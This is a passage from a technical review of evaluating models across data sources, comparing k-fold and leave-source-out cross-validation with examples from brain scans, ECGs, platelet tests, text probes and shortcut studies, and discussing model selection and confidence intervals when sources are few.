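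A simple case shows the size of these biases. Suppose each measurement is its source's offset plus random noise, where the offsets have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ². The model predicts every new value with the average of its training data, and each source has so many items that noise in this average is negligible. With K training sources, the average includes the mean of their offsets, which has variance τ²/K. A new source has an independent offset with variance τ², so the expected squared error is σ² + τ²(1 + 1/K). Leave-source-out cross-validation trains on one fewer source, so K becomes K − 1 in this formula. With random folds, the test item's own source contributes to the average and partly cancels the item's offset, so the expected squared error is σ² + τ²(1 − 1/K).

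| Number of sources | k-fold estimate | Error on a new source | Leave-source-out estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | σ² + 0.50τ² | σ² + 1.50τ² | σ² + 2.00τ² |
| 5 | σ² + 0.80τ² | σ² + 1.20τ² | σ² + 1.25τ² |
| 10 | σ² + 0.90τ² | σ² + 1.10τ² | σ² + 1.11τ² |

With two sources, the k-fold estimate is 1.00τ² too low and the leave-source-out estimate is 0.50τ² too high. With five, these biases shrink to 0.40τ² and 0.05τ², and for this crude model both approach zero as the number of sources grows. But a flexible model could distinguish the sources and fit each one's offset, and the k-fold estimate would then be σ² for any number of sources. The model's error on a new source would still be at least σ² + τ², because it could not have fitted that source's offset.

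Geras and Sutton tested the theory on Amazon reviews from ten product categories, treating each category as a source. They trained a simple word-based classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with 1,000 of each per category. Leave-source-out estimates were slightly pessimistic and approached the true out-of-source error as the data grew. The k-fold estimates were too optimistic and converged to a different value. Geras and Sutton once describe k-fold as the conservative choice in their theoretical section, but this contradicts their result and is probably a slip. Leave-source-out estimates varied more from one draw of the data to the next, but the two standard deviations were of the same order of magnitude.

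Geras and Sutton's analysis assumes sources of equal size, which Afendras and Markatou (2016) criticised as too restrictive in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*. They proposed a different out-of-source error, calculated by training on one other source at a time and averaging the results, weighted by source size. In their example, three sources have values centred on −μ, 0 and μ, each with variance 1, and the model again predicts the average of its training values. With ten values per source, Geras and Sutton's version gives an expected squared error of 1.05 + 1.5μ², while the alternative gives 1.1 + 2μ². The second is larger because a model trained on one source predicts a new source less accurately here than a model trained on two. The criticism about equal sizes is fair, but a team that will train its final model on all its sources needs an estimate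 for a model trained on several.

The more important assumption in practice is that the next hospital is drawn from the same population as those in the data. Researchers who use whichever hospitals publish their records have no guarantee of this, and the proof does not cover the kind of hospital that never publishes.

### Brain scans from eight centres

An early example shows how much of the optimism in pooled cross-validation can come from sources and how much from repeated measurements of the same people. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2012) describes an attempt to distinguish young people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls. The data covered 923 people from eight research centres. Some were scanned several times, giving 1,339 recordings in total.

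Olivetti and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on a combination of four kinds of input, including two from brain scans, and tested it in three ways. The balanced errors in the table follow from their published counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

| How they divided the data | Accuracy | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds of recordings | 80% | 22% |
| Ten random folds of people | 67% | 36% |
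| One centre left out at a time | 50% | 54% |

Keeping each person's recordings in the same fold lowered measured accuracy by 13 points, and keeping each centre's recordings in the same fold lowered it by another 17. The classifier was then less accurate than a model that labelled everyone a control would have been, since about 61 per cent of the people were controls.

The starting figure of 80 per cent was probably also inflated because Olivetti and colleagues chose the four inputs that had done best in an earlier test on the same recordings, and one of the four was a record of which centre and person each recording came from. With every available input, the three accuracies were 72, 67 and 57 per cent, a smaller fall that still ended below the accuracy of always answering "control". These results apply to one classifier and one way of representing the scans, and do not rule out that brain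 scans contain information about ADHD.

### Electrocardiograms from five collections

A larger comparison measured the bias of both procedures directly. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical machine learning*, assembled 103,438 of them from five public collections:

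| Source | Country | Recordings used |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman–Shaoxing and Ningbo | China | 43,814 |
| Shandong Provincial Hospital | China | 23,274 |
| PTB and PTB-XL | Germany and other European countries | 21,348 |
| G12EC | United States | 8,892 |
| CPSC and CPSC-Extra | China | 6,110 |

The models had to detect 16 diagnoses and normal heart rhythm. The sources differed in patients, equipment and labelling. Shandong used a different coding system from the other four and had no label for normal rhythm, so the researchers had to infer that label for the abnormal recordings. A source could also include several hospitals, as with CPSC, whose recordings came from 11.

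The fuller journal version, Leinonen (2024), compares four kinds of model. The researchers set aside each of the five collections in turn and applied both procedures to the other four, using four folds each time. They then trained a model on all four collections and measured its AUC on the fifth. To find the error in each estimate, they subtracted this measured AUC from it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these errors over the five collections. Higher AUC is better, so a positive error means the estimate was optimistic.

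| Model | k-fold: average miss | k-fold: standard deviation | Leave-source-out: average miss | Leave-source-out: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

These AUCs are averages over the separate labels. When the researchers instead combined all labels into one AUC, the k-fold estimates were too high by 0.062 to 0.180, and the average leave-source-out errors ranged from −0.022 to +0.008.

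The k-fold estimates were optimistic for every model, while the leave-source-out estimates had little average bias except for the transformer. The transformer's average bias was −0.030, about twice its standard error. This pessimism is expected in theory, because each round trains on three collections and the final model trains on four. All these averages are rough because there are only five test collections. For example, the residual network's average leave-source-out bias of −0.006 has a standard error of about 0.06.

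Leave-source-out estimates varied more than k-fold estimates in most cases, which offset part of their advantage. Switching from k-fold to leave-source-out reduced the root-mean-square error of the estimates, which combines bias and variability, from 0.076 to 0.026 for the boosted trees but only from 0.048 to 0.045 for the transformer. The k-fold estimates barely changed with the choice of collections and varied little between folds. A researcher who saw only those results could easily have taken the small spread as a sign that the model would do equally well on a new source.

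Cross-validation within a single collection also tended to overestimate performance on new collections. The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation within each collection and tested the resulting model on the other four. The average estimate was too high for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and training collection, by as much as 0.134. In some individual tests, however, AUC was higher on the new collection than in cross-validation, usually when that collection was Shandong. Testing on an easy new source can therefore fail to show that a k-fold estimate is too high.

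### A blood test that failed at a familiar hospital

Testing on left-out hospitals is not enough if the data also change over time within a hospital. Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, tried to detect breast cancer from RNA in platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. Earlier studies had suggested that tumours change this RNA. The team collected blood from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 without it at six hospitals, following a published protocol. They trained a support vector machine and a penalised regression on 71 per cent of the samples and tested them on the rest, where both had an AUC of 0.85.

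They then tested both on a new set of 37 patients and 36 controls. The laboratory staff did not know which samples came from patients, and a third party matched the predictions to the diagnoses. The AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, with 95 per cent intervals from about 0.4 to just under 0.7.

All the new samples came from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, one of the six original hospitals, and the staff followed the same protocol. But they collected these samples in 2017–2019, after the original study had finished. The new patients were also older, and 5 per cent had stage IV cancer, compared with 24 per cent in the internal test. The difference in stage can explain only a small part of the fall, because both classifiers had an AUC of 0.81 on early-stage patients in the internal test.

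Confounding probably inflated the internal result. Most controls came from one Amsterdam hospital, while a disproportionate share of patients came from the cancer institute and a hospital in Boston. On average, hospital explained 19 per cent of the variation in gene activity and cancer explained 14 per cent. The protocol allowed laboratories to wait up to 48 hours before separating the platelets. The cancer institute took 2 to 6 hours and the Amsterdam hospital took 12 to 24, a difference that may have affected genes involved in platelet activation.

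Liefaard and colleagues next trained a classifier only on the cancer institute's original samples. It correctly labelled all 100 patients from other hospitals, but also labelled 146 of the 149 controls as patients. Its AUC was 0.65, and even this figure partly reflects differences between two hospitals, because nearly all of these patients came from Boston and all of the controls from Amsterdam. On the institute's own later samples, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.62. Its training data included no samples from other hospitals, so confounding between hospitals could not have caused this poor result.

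For tests like this, each period or processing batch may need to count as a source. Leaving out one hospital at a time might well have exposed the inflated AUC, but it would not have measured how much results vary between batches at the same hospital.

### Holding out whole text datasets

Text researchers have begun to apply the same test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Two of the datasets used identical system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). Fomin merged them before testing so that one could not stay in training while the other served as a supposedly new source.

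For a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. Separate test sets supplied with six of the datasets gave 0.997, but they came from the same sources as the training data, so they did not test the probe on a new source either. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower with whole datasets left out than under cross-validation.

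Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often infer the label by recognising the dataset. But the accuracy gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mixture of both classes. On the datasets with their own test sets, it ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Some of the gap may come from removing the only examples of a particular kind of attack, which would make the test harder even for a probe that used no shortcuts.

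Other researchers train probes to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is being honest. They mostly train on one dataset and test on another, which is harder than holding out one dataset and training on the rest because the training data is less varied. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that such probes generally failed on new tasks, with some exceptions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on every dataset they had trained on. One probe, trained on an unusual kind of lying, had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truthfulness data, so it tended to rank false examples above true ones.

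*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found an even clearer reversal. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 of the language model onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, which means they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels swapped. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. This difference between layers did not show up in the scores on statements of the kind used in training.

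A probe trained on all the datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did well on each of them. This shows that one probe can serve all those datasets, but not that it would work on a new one, because none was left out of training. There is some evidence that training on varied datasets also helps a probe work on new ones. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites other work from 2026 in which joint training on diverse datasets improved transfer between them.

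Researchers testing detectors of machine-written text must also decide whether a source is the language model that wrote the text or the collection the text belongs to. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT answers from the HC3 collection and tested them on text from five other language models. One detector had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers to HC3 questions, whichever model wrote them. Another had AUCs of only 0.499 to 0.607 on the ELI5 collection. Researchers would have missed this failure if they had held out language models but not collections.

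*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested 70 held-out combinations of text type and language model. In a separate experiment, it swapped training and test data between two text collections based on the same online debating forum. Matching the language models used in training and testing had a large effect in that experiment, while prompt wording mattered less. The two studies used different detectors and data, so they do not show which change is generally worse. A developer who expects both new writers and new subjects should hold out both.

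### When a pooled split is the right test

Despite these results, Leinonen, like Baygin and colleagues, accepts k-fold cross-validation for a model that will serve the same hospitals that supplied the data. Such a model may legitimately use what it has learned about each hospital's equipment and patients. A leave-source-out estimate would remove this information and make the model look worse than it is for those hospitals.

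The mixture has to stay the same, though. The platelet classifiers failed at a hospital that had supplied training data, because its later samples differed from its earlier ones. The proportions of patients and controls also need to match those in actual use. A model that learns that most samples from one hospital are healthy will make more errors if that hospital sent only volunteers to the study and later sends patients with symptoms.

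Ecologists and soil scientists have a similar dispute about maps. They often train a model on field plots and use it to predict a property such as vegetation type for every square of a map. Spatial cross-validation leaves out whole areas rather than random plots. Its supporters point out that plots tend to be clustered, so a random test plot usually has a training plot close by. Critics answer that it tests the model much further from the training plots than most of the map is.

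Random folds and folds that leave out whole clusters can each correctly estimate the error for a different part of the same map. Suppose 70 per cent of the squares are near a labelled plot, where the model's error is 10 per cent, and 30 per cent are far from any plot, where the error is 30 per cent. The map's overall error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 per cent. If all the plots are clustered, random folds will give about 10 per cent, and leaving out whole clusters may give about 30. Testing on a random sample of squares from the whole map would estimate the 16 per cent directly. For mapping a neighbouring region with no plots, the 30 per cent figure is more relevant.

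### The cost of leaving out training data

Even when the target is a new source, leaving one source out can remove much of the training data, as with the Chapman–Shaoxing and Ningbo collection, which supplied 42 per cent of the ECGs. With only two or three hospitals, each round may also remove most of the variety. Leinonen acknowledges this but argues that caution is better than optimism when evaluating clinical models. That is reasonable when deciding whether to use a model on patients without further tests, but less convincing when deciding whether a model deserves a larger trial, because a pessimistic estimate could lead a team to abandon one that would have worked.

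A team with enough sources can check how much the loss of training data raises the error estimate by also leaving out two sources at a time. Suppose it has five sources, and the average error on a left-out source is 20 per cent after training on three and 18 per cent after training on four. The final model, trained on all five, will probably have an error a little below 18 per cent on a new source. If the two figures are almost equal, the loss of training data is probably raising the estimate only slightly.

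### Flaws that several datasets share

Leave-source-out estimates can also be too optimistic, because all the sources may share a gap or a shortcut. Dockès and colleagues describe a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans. The study that supplied the data required participants to be smokers and excluded people with recent medical problems such as pneumonia. A model trained on these scans might therefore classify signs of another disease as cancer. If other lung-cancer studies used the same entry rules, testing on each of them in turn would not reveal this error. Dockès and colleagues call an independently collected dataset a useful check but "no silver bullet".

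Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested how well external datasets expose shortcuts. They studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset, which answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. Such models may, for instance, choose a phrase because it is close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions by whether the shortcut leads to the right answer, then calculated how much a model's accuracy fell on the questions where it does not.

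The researchers ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts and again by their accuracy on each of five external datasets. If external tests expose shortcuts, the two rankings should be similar. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset used to rank the models by accuracy | Agreement with the ranking by shortcuts (τ) |
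|---|---|
| Average of the five external datasets | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation set (same source as training) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the external datasets were therefore much worse guides than ordinary same-source data. SQuAD may have had some advantage because the researchers measured the shortcuts on the same validation questions, but that would not explain why the external datasets differed so much from one another. Even a good overall correlation did not guarantee that the top-scoring model was the most robust. The best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23 per cent more than the most robust model.

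To find out whether the datasets shared these shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on each external dataset. All relied on at least some of the same shortcuts. The fall in accuracy was about five times as large for models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA as for a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut learned from SQuAD could therefore raise a model's score on an external dataset instead of lowering it. Yet TriviaQA was also among the best datasets for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts. Researchers cannot tell from an external dataset's origin alone whether it will reward shortcuts in this way, so they need to test for the ones they already know about.

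## Choosing a model and stating uncertainty when examples and sources are few

The comparisons in the previous section measured how well an already chosen model does on a new source, but the choice of model also depends on data. If the validation examples come from the training sources, choosing the model that does best on them can mean choosing one that does worse on other sources. And if there are only a few sources, the final error estimate is much less certain than one would expect from the number of test items.

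### What researchers decide with validation data

A neural network trained for too long can fit quirks of its training examples. Researchers therefore save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest validation error, which is called early stopping. They usually also use the validation data to choose the other settings and the decision threshold, and may use it to calibrate the model. All of these choices are tuned to the source of the validation data, which is why the threshold chosen for the Kermany X-rays worked poorly on the official test set.

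Choosing a model for its calibration can also conflict with choosing it for its accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, saved 51 checkpoints from each of 540 training runs on image datasets. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error was the untrained network in 94 per cent of runs. Its accuracy on the test source was under 3 per cent. An untrained network can be well calibrated because it has low confidence in every answer and is rarely right.

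They therefore kept only checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy, then picked the most reliable of these. On two datasets not used to develop the rule, it slightly improved the predicted probabilities on new sources. Average accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to +0.50. But across all 540 runs, including those used for development, 14 per cent lost at least one point of accuracy.

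### How validation can pick the worse model

Suppose a team trains a network on chemicals from database A and wants to use it on database B. It must choose between two checkpoints, whose true errors the team does not know:

| Checkpoint | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| After 15 passes through the training data | 13% | 16% |
| After 40 passes | 10% | 22% |

Between the two checkpoints, the network has learned some details that help only on A. If the team validates on 200 chemicals from A, the difference between the two measured errors has a standard error of about 3.2 points (treating the checkpoints' mistakes as independent). The later checkpoint will look better about 83 per cent of the time, so the expected error on B is 0.83 × 22 + 0.17 × 16 = 21 per cent. More validation data from A makes the team more likely to choose the checkpoint that does worse on B. With 2,000 validation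 chemicals, the team will almost always choose the later checkpoint, and the expected error on B rises to 22 per cent.

No rule that uses only data from the training sources can pick the better checkpoint for every target. Liu and colleagues prove this by taking an input on which two checkpoints disagree. Two possible targets each contain only that input, one labelled with the first checkpoint's answer and the other with the second's. The training sources are the same in both cases, so a rule that picks the right checkpoint for one target will pick the wrong one for the other. The proof allows any target, however strange, so it does not show how often selection fails between real hospitals or databases.

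### Selection rules for unseen sources

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways to choose a model for an unseen source. The first pools validation examples from all the training sources. The second uses leave-source-out cross-validation among the training sources. The third, called the oracle, uses labelled examples from the test source. It is not valid in practice, but it gives some idea of what better selection could achieve.

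They applied all three rules to nine training methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows the accuracy of plain training, which minimises the average error over the pooled training sources. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Selection rule | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
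|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-source-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Leave-source-out selection did worse than pooled validation, but about four-fifths of the 3.2-point gap came from Colored MNIST. In this artificial dataset, a digit's colour predicts its label, and one of the three sources reverses the relationship. Holding out one source for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, so a setting can look good because the model learned very little. On the other six datasets, the gap was less than a point.

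None of the eight methods designed for new sources beat plain training by more than a point on average under any of the three rules. The choice of rule could still change how two methods compared. On Colored MNIST, plain training scored 52.0 per cent and invariant risk minimisation 51.8 per cent under pooled validation, but under the oracle they scored 58.5 and 70.2 per cent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for unseen sources is incomplete unless its developers also specify how to choose its settings.

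Later work has not found a clearly better rule. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) first tried scoring each model by the average of its mean and worst accuracy on left-out sources. On product reviews, choosing models by this score lowered accuracy on the unseen category by 0.34 points compared with pooled validation. On pictures in different artistic styles, the result was inconclusive.

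Zaveri developed a second rule on two other image datasets. It shortlists the 16 of 64 settings that score best on pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest leave-source-out accuracy minus the standard deviation across sources. Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on 14 unseen sources from two more datasets. It beat pooled validation by 0.10 points on average (interval −0.69 to +0.96) but did worse on nine of the 14 sources. Individual results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) also found that selecting by accuracy on a left-out training source missed models that did better on the test source.

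Pooled validation can choose a model well even when it estimates error badly, so these results are consistent with the electrocardiogram comparison, in which leave-source-out estimates were much less biased. If pooled validation understates every candidate's error by 10 points, it still ranks the candidates correctly. Leave-source-out selection helps only when the candidates lose different amounts of accuracy on a new source and testing on the left-out sources identifies those that lose most. A team can therefore reasonably choose its settings by pooled validation, as long as it measures the final error on sources kept out of both training and selection.

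### When accuracy on familiar sources predicts accuracy elsewhere

Choosing a model by pooled validation works well if models that are more accurate on the training sources also tend to be more accurate on new ones. Researchers have often found this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", but it has exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the relationship can be negative in real data, and that earlier studies could have missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

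*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy on training and test sources commonly rises together partly because of how researchers build their test collections. If a shortcut works on both sources, a model that uses it gains accuracy on both. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube could do well at any hospital whose archive contains treated patients, yet miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. Higher accuracy across the archives would therefore not show that the models had become more useful.

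Average accuracy on a new source can also hide a group of patients for whom models that do better on familiar sources tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar sources and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. But they found a subset of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the new source, for which the correlation was −0.60.

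They found this subset by searching for images that made the correlation as low as possible, so it does not represent a typical group of patients. However, they measured the correlation on models not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most misclassified images gave a negative correlation. The reversal is therefore not just an accident of the search, but a hospital would still need labels for its own patients to choose a model using the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the published abstract they say only that it "can be".

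Validation scores are least dependable as a guide to test scores when the source is confounded with the label. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, built text datasets in which about 20 per cent of items from one source and 80 per cent from the other were positive, then reversed these shares in the test set. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of source and label a model handled worst. A model's score on the original mixture did not predict its score on the reversed one, but they compared only five training runs of the same design per dataset, which may have been too similar to reveal much of a relationship. A stronger result is that no checkpoint did nearly as well on the reversed mixture as on the original, so even using the test labels to choose a checkpoint would not have prevented the drop in accuracy.

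A team with unlabelled items from the target source can check whether choosing the model with the best accuracy on the familiar source is likely to work. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on each source. If agreement on the target source plotted against agreement on the familiar source follows a straight line across pairs, accuracy usually does too, so the team can use that method. The check requires a varied set of models, and the link between agreement and accuracy is empirical and may fail on a new task.

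### Nested leave-source-out selection

A team that picks its settings by leave-source-out error should not report the winning figure as the expected error on a new source, because the lowest of many measured errors is usually low partly by luck. Nested selection avoids this by setting aside one source, A, for testing. The team runs leave-source-out cross-validation on the remaining sources for every setting, picks the best setting, retrains on all of those sources and tests once on A. It also sets the threshold and calibration without using A. It then repeats these steps with each other source in A's place. The average test error estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the selection. To build the final model, the team runs the selection once more on all the sources.

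This leaves little data for the inner models, which train on K − 2 of the K sources. The team can reuse some of these models, because one trained on neither source A nor source B can be validated on B when A is the test source, and on A when B is the test source. The table counts the inner training runs needed with this reuse.

| Sources | Sources in each inner training set | Inner training runs per setting |
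|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 45 |

With five sources and 20 settings, the team needs 200 inner runs and another five to retrain the selected models. For small datasets, the computing time matters less than the loss of variety in the training data. With three sources, each inner model trains on only one, and the settings that suit it may be too cautious for a final model trained on all three. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoided leave-source-out selection for these reasons and used a separate validation source that matched neither the training nor the test data. This takes less computing time, but the choice of settings depends on the peculiarities of one source. With three sources, it may be better to fix the settings in advance from earlier work on similar data and use all three for leave-source-out testing.

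### Why more items cannot make up for too few sources

Suppose a model's error varies between sources with variance τ², and the loss on individual items within a source has variance σ². A team tests the model on k sources with m items each. The measured error on one source differs from the overall mean because of the source itself, which contributes τ², and because of the items drawn from it, which contribute σ²/m. Averaging over k independent sources divides both by k:

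variance of the average = τ²/k + σ²/(km).

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. Even with unlimited items, the variance cannot fall below τ²/k.

For example, if the average error is 20 per cent, σ² is about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With a between-source standard deviation of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, 100 items from each of three sources give a standard error of 3.7 points. Collecting ten times as many items from the same three sources reduces it only to 3.0 points. Taking 30 items from each of ten sources reduces it to 2.8, so 300 items from ten sources give a slightly smaller standard error than 3,000 from three. The standard error of about 2 points for the biodegradability comparison included only the item term, so it does not describe the uncertainty for a new database.

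The team must also estimate the between-source standard deviation, which is difficult with few sources. Suppose three sources have errors of 15, 20 and 25 per cent, with no item noise. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 5, so the standard error of the mean is 5/√3 = 2.9 percentage points. If the standard deviation were known, a 95 per cent interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either way. When it is estimated from three values, the multiplier rises to 4.30, from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the interval is 20 per cent ± 12 percentage points.

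A hospital that wants to adopt the model needs a different interval, one for its own error rather than the average over many hospitals. Its error varies around the mean with standard deviation τ, and the mean is uncertain too, so the half-width is 4.30 × 5 × √(1 + 1/3) = 25 points. Three sources with errors between 15 and 25 per cent are therefore compatible with an error anywhere from 0 to 45 per cent at a fourth. The table gives both half-widths for the same standard deviation of 5 points.

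| Sources | Half-width for the mean error | Half-width for one new source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.4 points | 24.8 points |
| 5 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11.9 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 10.4 |

With more sources, the first interval shrinks towards zero, but the second never falls below about 10 points, because hospitals really do differ.

Item noise widens both intervals. With 100 items per source, it would typically raise the standard deviation of the three measured errors from 5 to 6.4 points. The half-widths would then be about 16 points for the mean and 32 for the error measured on 100 items from a new source. A team usually starts from measured errors, whose spread already includes this noise, so adding it again would count it twice.

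These intervals assume that errors across sources are roughly normally distributed and independent. In leave-source-out cross-validation, the errors are not fully independent because the models share most of their training data. Geras and Sutton developed variance estimators for cross-validation by source and report that these give much more accurate confidence intervals and tests for comparing algorithms.

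Comparing two models can take far fewer sources than estimating the error of either. If a second model has errors of 13, 18 and 22 per cent on the same three sources, its errors are 2, 2 and 3 points lower than the first model's. The average difference is 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 3.8, again before accounting for item noise. The interval is this narrow because the same sources are hard for both models, so most of the variation between sources cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

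### How much scores move between random splits

Even within one dataset, a score depends on which people end up in each fold. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured this for programs that detect facial action units, the small muscle movements that make up an expression. They used BP4D+, a standard collection of facial recordings, and kept all images of a person in the same fold. They trained and tested a network on four different random divisions of the people into three folds.

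Multiplying the standard deviation of each action unit's F1 score across folds by 1.96 gave an average margin of ±0.065 over 12 units. The margin was about ±0.02 for cheek raising, which occurs in about half of the images, but ±0.156 for lip pressing, which occurs in 3 to 5 per cent. The F1 score for lip pressing ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 with the same network design and dataset. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was steadier, with an average margin of ±0.034.

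Hinduja and colleagues listed 17 methods published between 2021 and 2026. The methods' average F1 scores on BP4D+ ranged from 0.627 to 0.668, a spread of 0.041. Because this is smaller than 0.065, they concluded that much of the ranking can't be reliably distinguished from the effects of the split.

That comparison overstates the noise. The margin of ±0.065 is for one action unit in one fold, whereas a published score averages 12 units and usually three folds. Based on the standard deviations for each unit, and assuming the folds are independent, the margin for such an average would be about ±0.013 if the units varied independently and ±0.038 if they all rose and fell together. The margin for the difference between two methods tested on different splits would be between ±0.019 and ±0.053. The gap between the best and worst methods may be real, but the 0.019 gap between the best and the median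 is doubtful, as are many of the improvements of 0.01 to 0.02 that papers report. Testing both methods on the same folds would cancel some of this noise.

Hinduja and colleagues also left out each of five datasets in turn. The F1 for detecting the lip movement in a smile was 0.876 when BP4D+ was left out and 0.485 when UNBC, which contains recordings of people in pain, was left out. The standard deviation of F1 was about 0.16 across the five datasets, compared with 0.017 across random splits of BP4D+. Part of the variation between datasets comes from class proportions, since the movement appears in 58 per cent of BP4D+ images and 14 per cent of UNBC images, and F1 tends to fall when positives are rare.

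They recommend leaving out whole datasets partly because each dataset can be left out in only one way, which removes the randomness of the split. But the average still depends on which five datasets exist, and five is a small sample by the formula above. They also tested only one model this way, so their results do not show whether whole-dataset tests rank methods more consistently.

### Very small validation and test sets

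Some test sets contain only a handful of items, so even a perfect score leaves the true error uncertain. If a model makes no mistakes on ten independent test items, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its error runs from 0 to 31 per cent. With five items, it runs from 0 to 52 per cent. Estimates for a single class are just as uncertain when that class has few test items. Cheng's consensus model identified all four biodegradable chemicals in its test set of 27, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40 per cent.

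For numerical predictions, the choice of measure also matters. *Investigating the influence of data splitting on the predictive ability of QSAR/QSPR* (2011) rebuilt six published chemical models with five ways of choosing the test compounds. The external validation coefficient, Q², changed more with the split than the root-mean-square error did, and this mattered most for test sets of five to ten compounds. Q² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the measured values, so it depends on how widely those values vary in the test set. With a root-mean-square error of 0.5, Q² is 0.75 if the test values have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.31 if they have a standard deviation of 0.6. The study recommends reporting both measures.

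It also found better external scores when researchers chose the split using the compounds' structural descriptors rather than their measured values alone. This may be partly because such methods tend to put the most unusual compounds in the training set, so the test compounds resemble the training ones. A good score on such a test set is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will perform on compounds from a new source.

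Tiny validation sets also make model selection unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined methods for removing shortcuts when the validation set had only two examples of a rare group. It warns that an extensive search can turn up a model that classifies both correctly by chance. If each of 20 models has a 50 per cent chance of classifying each example correctly, and their errors are independent, at least one will get both right 99.7 per cent of the time. In the study's experiments, validation scores consistently overestimated test scores and were sometimes highest for the wrong setting.

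### Resampling by source

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the one at hand. To describe performance on new sources, a team should resample whole sources:

1. Draw k sources at random from the k test sources, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each drawn source's items together. If people contributed several items each, resample people within the source, keeping each person's items together.
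3. Calculate the average error over the drawn sources.
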